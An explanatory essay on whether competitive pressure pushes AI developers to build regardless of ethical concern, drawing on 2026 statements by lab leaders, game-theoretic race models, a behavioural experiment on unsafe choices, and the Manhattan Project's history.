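# Does competition drive AI developers to build powerful systems regardless of ethical concern?

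## What does it mean to say that competition makes AI developers build?

A common claim is that frontier AI developers cannot stop or slow down for ethical reasons, because a rival would build the same systems anyway. Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Heads of these companies make this claim, and so do politicians. The claim is partly a prediction about how firms behave under pressure and partly a moral one, since people who make it often mean that the builder is not to blame.

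The claim drew new attention in late 2026, when the leaders of rival companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast while their companies continued to advance it. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers had to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, but called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Hours later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, asked for limits on how far superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people. It also described it as "imperative to continue building smarter AI". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September.

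Between the two rounds of warnings, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and then two more models, as a sceptical commentator noted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, it also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. The companies have therefore acted on the worry only partly, and they most often cite competition as the reason.

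### The argument, step by step

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Being first pays.
2. Caution costs time.
3. Rivals will not wait.
4. So a developer who stops changes only who wins.

The first premise makes the contest a race, meaning that arriving first brings a large reward and each party's speed depends on what it expects the others to do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list what an early lead can bring a company: patents or secrets, customers who would find it hard to switch, and first access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. They also warn that the advantage may not exist. A latecomer can draw on the leader's research, see what customers want and work under clearer rules, and some scholars think latecomers often do better.

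Competitive pressure also depends on whether the race has a finish line. People who expect one usually think that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, might make a small lead permanent. Without a finish line, developers compete indefinitely to stay ahead. A developer that delays briefly then loses only a brief period of advantage, and a leader who is far enough ahead has little reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

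The second premise is easier to accept. Testing takes staff and time that could have gone into capability, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes it as obvious that developing human-level AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. Caution can also reduce performance, as when a carmaker limits the speed of a self-driving car, and a company can lose revenue by declining to build a product. But unsafe products lose customers and invite lawsuits, so some caution pays for itself. This incentive depends on buyers being able to tell a safe system from an unsafe one, and Askell and colleagues doubt that they can when the system is a complex model.

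The third premise is about what developers expect their rivals to do. "We can't pause", US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, answered the November essays with "Development is paramount" (The Free Press Journal, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). Few rules force anyone to wait, and in the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most risk management efforts remained voluntary. But the premise does not always hold for every rival. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says OpenAI will unilaterally hold off on further scaling where needed.

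Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them. Rivals may be building quickly partly because of the developer who is considering stopping. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If he is right, a leader who drops out leaves the others with less to copy and less to fear, so the same system might arrive later. The argument must also assume that the rivals are close behind and that their pace does not depend on the developer who stops. Amodei gives some support for the first assumption when he writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but nobody has shown that the second is true.

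The word "only" also hides something. If one developer is more careful than another, who wins affects how dangerous the result is.

### A strong claim and a weak one

People who use this argument switch between two claims. The strong claim is that competition determines what gets built, so ethical concern makes no important difference. The weak claim is that competition makes developers move faster or take more risk than they would without rivals, but they can still hold back.

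To refute the strong claim, we would need a case in which developers held back on ethical grounds and the technology then did not appear elsewhere, appeared much later, or came with better safeguards than it otherwise would have. A delay at one company is not enough if a rival fills the gap. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore weak evidence until we know what its competitors did in the meantime. Defenders of the strong claim could also dismiss any counterexample by saying afterwards that whatever changed did not matter, so the tests should be set beforehand: whether the system exists, when it arrives, and how safe it is.

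The weak claim would be hard to defend if developers behaved the same with and without rivals, for example if a company with no competitors tested its models no longer than a company with a close competitor, or if no company sped up when a rival caught up. The weak claim allows for pauses, so they don't count against it. When Altman says that slowing down came "at a real competitive cost", he is reporting the pressure that the weak claim predicts. He is also reporting that OpenAI slowed down anyway, which counts against the view that no company can.

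### "Regardless of ethical concern"

The phrase can describe three different states of mind.

Some developers may see no serious danger, in which case competition has no ethical concern to override. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that some technology leaders bristled in September at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Better evidence of danger might change an unconcerned developer's mind, but an offer by rivals to slow down would not.

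The developer may instead feel the concern and override it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant expected market forces to push firms to release models even when they understood internally that outsized harms were probable. That is an outsider's forecast, and cases from inside AI developers are hard to interpret. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He was defending Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the same fear. Hubinger was still in his post, but that doesn't show he had overridden his concern, since he may well have stayed because of it.

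The remaining possibility is that the concern becomes a reason to build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building deprives humanity of the benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He founded Anthropic on the theory that total risk would be lower with the company than without it. Pachocki has similarly argued that the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. A Chinese commentary on his essay, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) (roughly, "Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes must not scare us"), replied that a man who says both that he must be fastest and that everyone should slow down can carry out only the first half. This is a good objection to a company acting alone, but a weaker one if some rule could bind all the companies at once.

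The word "regardless" doesn't fit the "better us than them" case well, because the developer's ethical concern affects what gets built by adding another competitor to the race.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model of people who don't practise restraint even though they would all be better off if they did. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either be careful or rush. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and the dilemma depends only on how they rank.

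| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 1 each, though both could have had 3. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer gains by changing only its own choice, so good intentions on one side aren't enough to change it.

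The payoffs stand for everything a developer values, including its ethical concerns, so concern about disaster can change the game. Suppose both developers fear a catastrophe enough that winning by rushing is worth only 2 to them instead of 4. Each then does best by being careful if its rival is careful, since 3 beats 2, but still does best by rushing if its rival rushes. This gives two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both rush, and which one they reach depends on trust. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 3*p* to A on average and rushing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Being careful is therefore better when *p* is above one half. With the original numbers, rushing is better by exactly 1 at every value of *p*, so greater trust would not make being careful the better choice.

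Game theorists call the second version an assurance game. The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a formal model of AI races in which it is one of four possible cases. Which version fits the AI companies depends on what their leaders want. Taken at face value, the leaders' statements of autumn 2026 describe an assurance game, in which each would slow down if the others did. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, is skeptical of these statements. He points to technology companies' long record of saying one thing while their lobbyists work for the opposite, and to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

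The table shows a single choice, but a race to the bottom happens over time, as rivals lower their safety standards in response to one another. For example, one developer cuts its testing from eight weeks to six, and the other then cuts its own to five. Amodei hopes for the reverse, a race to the top, in which rivals copy one another's safety practices to win staff, customers or trust. He says he has seen this happen in recruitment, where companies that lost candidates to Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices soon took an interest in that practice.

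An externality is a harm that falls on others, so the person or company causing it leaves it out of their decisions. Askell and colleagues give the example of a Volkswagen recall over a brake fault that could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Even without competitors, a company would have too little reason to protect the pedestrians.

### Companies, scientists and states

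"Competition" covers at least three kinds of contest. Companies compete for customers, investors and staff. Scientists compete for credit, which goes mostly to whoever gets a result first, so a researcher can feel pressure to be first even at a company with no commercial rival. States compete for security and influence, and may see falling behind as a danger as well as a loss of income.

A government can hold all the companies on its territory to one standard, so that none gains by cutting corners, but no authority has that power over the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes this point about races to the bottom in general. Rivalry between companies and rivalry between states also reinforce each other. When Bessent cites China as a reason not to pause, he uses the rivalry between states as a reason not to restrain the rivalry between companies.

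### How to tell whether a rival was the cause

Competition makes a company hurry if the company would have taken more care without competitors. Suppose a company releases a model after hurried testing, a week after a competitor released one. The timing alone doesn't show that the competitor caused the hurry, because the company might have hurried anyway. Askell and colleagues make the same comparison when they argue that competition can lead companies to invest less in responsible development than they would in its absence.

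Competition may explain only a small part of why a developer tests too little. Suppose a developer would test a model for six weeks with no rivals and four weeks with a rival close behind, while twelve weeks would be best for the public. The rival accounts for two weeks of the eight-week shortfall. The other six come from causes that would exist without rivals, such as impatience for the gains and indifference to harm to strangers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) formally divides the pull to race in a similar way, into discounting (valuing a gain less the later it comes), the externality of shared danger, and a part due to the contest.

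Researchers cannot observe the same company both with and without competition, so they need substitutes. They can follow a developer before and after a rival catches up, compare leaders with laggards, or run experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily. This is decent evidence that rivalry itself can change behaviour, but weaker evidence about companies, which have boards, lawyers and customers to answer to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that competition does not invariably reduce safety, and that anyone who claims it did in a particular setting has to establish the effect there.

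Executives' accounts of their own motives also call for caution, because "We had no choice" is a convenient thing for a developer to believe. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, sees a commercial motive in the calls for regulation too, since giants can afford rules that start-ups cannot. He may be right, but the competitive pressure could still be real.

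Several explanations other than competition could account for the same conduct. Money is the obvious one, because a developer with no competitor would still want the revenue. Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in an essay published in January 2026, according to Quartz. Curiosity may be enough for researchers who want to see whether something can be done, and working on the most powerful system of the day helps their careers. Someone who believes, as Amodei does, that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade would have a reason to hurry even without competitors. Some developers may also have underestimated the danger.

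## Why would a developer that fears the risk race anyway?

Economists and AI researchers have built models in which a developer sensibly pursuing its own goals cuts corners on safety, even though it sees the danger and would suffer in a disaster like everyone else. The models differ on when this happens, mostly because they make different assumptions about who gets hurt and how much a small lead is worth.

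### Patent races

The oldest of these models are about patents. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) described several identical firms competing for one invention. Each firm chooses how much to spend on research. Spending more raises its chance of success in any given year, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, among other economists, published related models in 1980.

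Loury found that when more firms compete, each spends less, but the invention arrives sooner. To take invented numbers, suppose two firms would each have a 10% chance of success per year and five firms would each have 6%. Going from two firms to five raises the combined rate from about 20% to about 30% a year and shortens the average wait from about five years to a little over three.

So rivalry can speed up a technology even while it discourages every firm in the race. A patent race of this kind endangers nobody, because the firms can only go faster by spending more. An AI developer might also go faster by taking less care.

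### A race in which caution costs points

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, added that possibility. Their model, which a journal published in 2016, has *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
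- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

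The maximum capability, *μ*, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score. That point rarely changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it nearly always can if they range from 0 to 0.5.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams are therefore in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this when they wrote, since groups knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

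We can find that *s* by supposing that one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. The cut helps if it turns a loss into a win. The team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere on a range of length *μ*, so the chance that it is close enough behind the best rival's for the cut to matter is *ε*/*μ*, however many rivals there are. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, because the AI succeeds with probability *s* in either case and the team values its own success *e* more than a rival's. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*.

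The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*. In that case, the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster with no benefit, so its expected harm is *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting while the gain exceeds the cost. But the gain shrinks as *s* falls, since beating a rival is worth little if the AI will probably cause a disaster whoever builds it. The teams stop where *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives:

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

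This applies when *μ* is below *en*. When *μ* is at least *en*, no team benefits from cutting safety, even from a starting point of complete safety, so all teams choose *s* = 1.

When *μ* is 1.5, two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 1.5/2, or 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. Five such teams each choose 1.5/5, or 0.3, and the risk is 70%. Adding teams raises the risk because a team with many rivals will probably lose, and in this model a team's own recklessness has no consequences for it if it loses. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, *en* is 1, which is below *μ*, so both choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

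Every team in the model considers disaster the worst possible result, yet two teams with an enmity of 1 still accept a 25% chance of it. A team without rivals would choose complete safety, so all of the danger comes from rivalry. This follows from the model's assumption that the only drawback of safety is falling behind in the race.

In the model, developers who build because they think "better us than them" have high enmity (*e*), which makes teams less careful. Sincere ethical concern of this sort would therefore make the race more dangerous. If the belief is correct, the developer may still be right to accept some extra risk, but the model doesn't show whether it is correct.

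### Why information can hurt

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They found that ignorance is always safest. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 1.5:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 25% | 50% | 51.9% |
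| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 33.3% | 29.6% |

When teams know only their own capability, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a limit of 1, where *c* is its capability. For two teams with an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2, and the strongest possible team, with 1.5, chooses 0.75. Teams that didn't know even their own capability would all choose 0.75, so knowing it makes every team less careful except the strongest possible one. The stronger of the two teams wins, and its capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50%.

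A weak team takes more risk because it knows that it will probably lose, and extra danger only hurts it if it wins. Strong teams also have more to worry about than they would if teams did not know their capabilities. Strong teams are more careful than weak ones, so the teams' scores are closer together than their capabilities, and a team can overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety.

When every team knows all the capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the next. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the team behind can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore keep the other team from trying only if *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1, this limit equals the lead, so a lead of 0.2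 allows a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

Two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1.5 are 0.5 apart on average, which suggests a risk of 50%. The actual risk is slightly higher, 51.9%, because a lead of 1 already allows complete safety and any lead beyond that adds none.

The finding that private information is safer than public information is less robust than the finding that ignorance is safer. In the last row of the table, where enmity is lower, public information is safer than private information. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also object that in the original model even the smallest lead guarantees a win. In real races, a slightly weaker team can win by luck, so in their model a higher score raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

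In their version, learning about a rival can raise or lower the risk. Teams that find they are close may cut corners, while teams that find they are far apart may feel less pressure to do so. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu's later version of the work, concludes that public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead almost guarantees a win. So the model gives no general reason for AI developers to hide their progress from one another.

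Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous as overall safety depends more on the losers, because losers tend to be weaker teams, which cut the most corners, and because every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

### Do more rivals make things worse?

In the original model with ignorant teams, adding teams never reduces the danger. In Polborn's model (*Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, 2025), however, the danger is greatest with two competitors, and adding more makes everyone more careful.

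Polborn assumes that every developer ends up with a working product and competes with it. Each chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but past some unknown point they trigger a catastrophe that harms all the developers. The developer with the loosest restrictions therefore determines the risk for all of them.

A developer that is stricter than its least careful rival gives up strength without making anyone safer, because that rival sets the level of danger. As a result, in any stable outcome where developers don't randomize their choices, they all choose the same restrictions, even if some care about winning much more than others. The developer most eager to win determines how much restraint the group can sustain, so one developer with little ethical concern could cancel the effect of all the others' concern.

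Extra competitors help because, in a crowded contest, a developer that slightly loosens its restrictions is less likely to change who wins. Loosening still adds to the risk of a catastrophe, which would harm that developer whether or not it was going to win. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer's recklessness matters only if it wins, which becomes less likely as rivals join. The two models differ on the effect of extra competitors largely because a loser can cause a disaster only in the first.

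Polborn's result also has a limit. By his formula, three competitors are worse than two once the most eager developer gains more from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. A developer who believes the catastrophe would be human extinction would have to value winning extraordinarily highly to meet that condition. The condition is easier to imagine being met if "catastrophe" means mass unemployment, which Polborn also has in mind.

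His model supports the strong claim better than most models do, but only at one extreme. If slightly looser restrictions are nearly certain to decide who wins, all the developers drop them completely, even if each values victory very little compared with survival. If the advantage is smaller, restraint can last, but only if developers expect it of one another, because total recklessness is always a possible equilibrium.

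*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a later paper co-written by Polborn, reaches a different conclusion about the effect of the number of competitors. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous when it does.

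A regulator would have to judge which of these models describes AI better before relying on them to decide whether to allow another competitor. Regulators also don't fully control the number of competitors. Naudé and Dimitri (2018) argue in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* that only the most competitive teams take part in a winner-takes-all race that requires heavy investment. They think the difficulty of AGI will keep the number of teams small.

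### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it. Below that level, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI.

Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a firm will suffer in a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

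It can be rational to race despite fearing the risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 100. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 10 and the others get nothing. The expected value is then −12 for the winner (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100) and −20 for the others. Every firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, which is worth 0, but if somebody is going to build it, each would rather be the one that does.

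The conclusion depends on how the other firms respond if one drops out. With five equally matched firms, a firm that races has a one-in-five chance of the prize, so racing is worth −18.4 on average. Dropping out is worth −20 if the risk stays at 20%. But if the remaining four became slightly more careful and the risk fell below 18.4%, even a selfish firm would do better by dropping out.

According to the UChicago Harris account of the model, if one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing because a company that merely announces caution could quietly go back to racing.

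The paper uses the same reasoning to explain why heads of AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A company in such a race may want rules that bind everyone, because they would let it slow down without falling behind. Calling for regulation is consistent with both this motive and the commercial one that David Sacks suspects. A company's position on rules that would burden it as much as its rivals would be more informative.

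Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. Below the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms that expect to benefit from AGI spend some of the extra money on safety. Above that number, extra resources increase the risk.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* describes a similar trap for states. An investor facing great uncertainty normally does best to wait. But a state that waits while another builds AGI still suffers if that AGI causes a disaster, so waiting doesn't protect it in the usual way.

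### Letting a rival go first

Competition can also make companies wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that must each decide when to release an AI system. A firm can release its system in the first of two periods, in which case everybody learns whether it is safe, or spend that period testing it. A firm whose released system proves unsafe pays for the damage it is liable for and can then withdraw the system.

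In one version, testing finds every fault and the two systems are so alike that both are safe or both are unsafe. Suppose the chance that they are unsafe is one in five. A safe system earns 1 per period from the whole market, and an unsafe one costs 5 in liability. Two firms that release together split both profits and liability equally. A firm that releases first keeps 80% of the market when the other joins later. These numbers are invented, but putting them into the model gives the following results, with firm A's first:

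| | B tests first | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.16, 0.44 |
| **A releases at once** | 0.44, 0.16 | 0.30, 0.30 |

Each firm does better by releasing its system immediately, whether or not the other tests first, although both would be better off if both tested. This is another prisoner's dilemma, created by the market share a firm gains from an early lead. The danger is greater when the two systems are more alike, because if one is safe, the other is more likely to be safe too. A head start benefits a firm only if it would otherwise have to share the market with a rival whose system is also safe.

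Now suppose that going first secures only 55% of the market. If B releases at once, A gets 0.30 by doing the same and 0.36 by waiting to see what happens to B's customers. When testing is too poor to substitute for watching a rival's release, both firms may wait, each hoping the other will go first. Choi and colleagues find that firms can then release their systems later than would be best for their joint profits.

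For a given head start, as a system becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late, and eventually neither releases in the first period, whether they compete or cooperate. Fear of the consequences can therefore stop a competitive firm, but in this model the firm fears its own legal liability. If the law makes it pay for only a small part of the harm, it may release too early even as a monopolist.

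Choi and colleagues also find cases where each firm would wait if it expected the other to wait. They call the resulting rush a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". As in the assurance game, the firms could avoid this race by trusting each other.

Two features limit how well the model applies to the gravest risks. In the model, firms can withdraw an unsafe system after one period of damage, which they could not do if the system escaped human control. The model also starts when both systems already exist. A company might delay releasing one system and still hurry to train the next, so evidence of delayed releases would not show that competition leaves developers free to stop building.

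### From the models to actual companies

All of these models assume that caution puts a developer at a disadvantage in the race, so they aren't evidence that it does, or that the disadvantage is large. They can't provide forecasts either. The 25% risk for two teams follows from setting *μ* to 1.5 and enmity to 1, and no one has a way to measure either number for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Competitors in the models also tend to share an accurate view of the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that chooses a safety level of 0.75 knows it is accepting a 25% chance of disaster. Actual developers disagree widely about the danger. If one cuts its testing, the models alone cannot show whether it feared the risk and raced anyway or thought the risk was small.

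*Racing to the precipice* also simplifies by having each team choose its level of safety once and keep to it until the end. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that a company's investment in safety may change radically over time. For example, its leaders might become more careful after seeing something alarming in their own systems. The company's behaviour early in a race would then be a poor guide to its behaviour near the end.

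A company in these models is also a single decision-maker, with no researchers who threaten to leave, no board that can dismiss the chief executive and usually no government that might step in. Such pressures could make a company more careful than its competitive position suggests, or less careful if its investors are impatient.

The models are more useful for showing which facts about AI companies would matter, such as whether a small lead brings a large reward, whether companies cut their testing when a rival gets close, and whether a trailing company's system could harm everyone. The answers might differ between companies and over time. In several of the models, developers who fear the risk choose complete safety under some conditions and almost none under others, so the claim that competition drives developers regardless of ethical concern needs evidence that the AI industry meets the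 second set of conditions.

### Testing the idea on people

Researchers can study some of these questions by observing how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half.

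The players also earned points in each round. If both chose Safe they got 1 each, and if both chose Unsafe they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. The prize for being ahead at the end was much larger, at 100 points (worth £2), and tied players split it.

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner could then lose all their earnings from the race in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 90% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

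The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers registered before collecting it. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose it about 56% of the time in both groups in the main analysis, which covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe.

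The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This suggests that people respond to risk when it is low enough, but the comparison is weak. About 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the researchers ran the sessions months apart. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the main analysis, which controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

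A 10% maximum risk also makes Unsafe a reasonable choice even without much competitive pressure. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 after allowing for the setback. With a 90% maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect only about 7. Some Unsafe play still made sense at the 90% maximum, because a single Unsafe move in an otherwise safe nine-round race would turn a tie into a win at a 10% risk of a setback.

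With their predictions unsupported, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the version of the main analysis. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057, against a threshold of 0.05). That analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, a difference that may explain part of the apparent copying.

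The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but only when both had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113), and the two versions differed only in whether they accounted for each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of a fear of falling behind, though such a fear may well exist.

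There is better evidence that people copy a rival's risky move, though it also comes from an after-the-fact search of the data. This copying fits the idea of a race to the bottom, but it could also work in the other direction, because players were more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had.

The players risked a few pounds of their own money, and a setback hurt nobody else, so the experiment didn't test whether people would override a concern for others to win. And since every player had an opponent, it cannot show how often they would have chosen Unsafe without one.

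## What does the making of nuclear weapons show?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-known case of scientists building a dangerous technology because they feared an enemy would build it first. Most of the important documents are now public, so historians can check whether the rival existed, what the builders believed about it, and what happened to those who objected.

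### The fear of a German bomb

In September 1933, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more. He kept the idea secret for six years, as Haydn Belfield recounts in *Are you really in a race?* (2022).

Secrecy became harder after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Early in 1939, Szilard asked physicists in New York and Paris not to publish measurements that would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi, in New York, reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway that spring, and the Americans then did the same. Credit for the discovery was at stake, and one group's refusal was enough to end the attempt at secrecy.

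Starting in 1940, American journals held back papers on splitting the atom, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

By then, Szilard had helped to start the American programme. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and it took 0.4% of the country's GDP in its most expensive year. Franck, Hughes and colleagues wrote in *The Franck Report* (1945) that fear of Germany was "the main motivation" of the scientists who pressed for the programme.

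Germany decided in June 1942 not to attempt a full weapons programme. Belfield gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other weapons needed the same scarce labour and materials. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. None of these was a moral objection to the weapon. Germany was not responding to the Americans either. Its physicists knew so little about American progress that Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

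The Americans were therefore racing a rival that had dropped out before they built their first reactor. That doesn't mean they were wrong to start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that facing Hitler without a bomb would do 100 units of harm, that having one's own bomb would prevent that harm, and that bringing atomic weapons into the world early would do 10 units of harm. Building is worthwhile if the chance of a German bomb is above 10%, and in 1941 a well-informed physicist could easily have put it higher. Belfield agrees that the scientists were "arguably right" to begin, given what they knew.

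The same calculation says that they should have stopped, or at least thought again, once the chance fell close to zero.

### After the rival had gone

The Manhattan Project sent an intelligence mission, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission found the papers of a leading German physicist, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, which showed that Germany was nowhere near having one. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later recalled telling an army officer that the Americans would not have to use theirs. The officer answered that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

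Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was then working at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from a 1985 essay, he says he asked to leave when it became clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb, because "the whole purpose" of his being there had gone. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren writes in *Retrospective*, an obituary in the journal Science, that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed.

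Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all of these scientists belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

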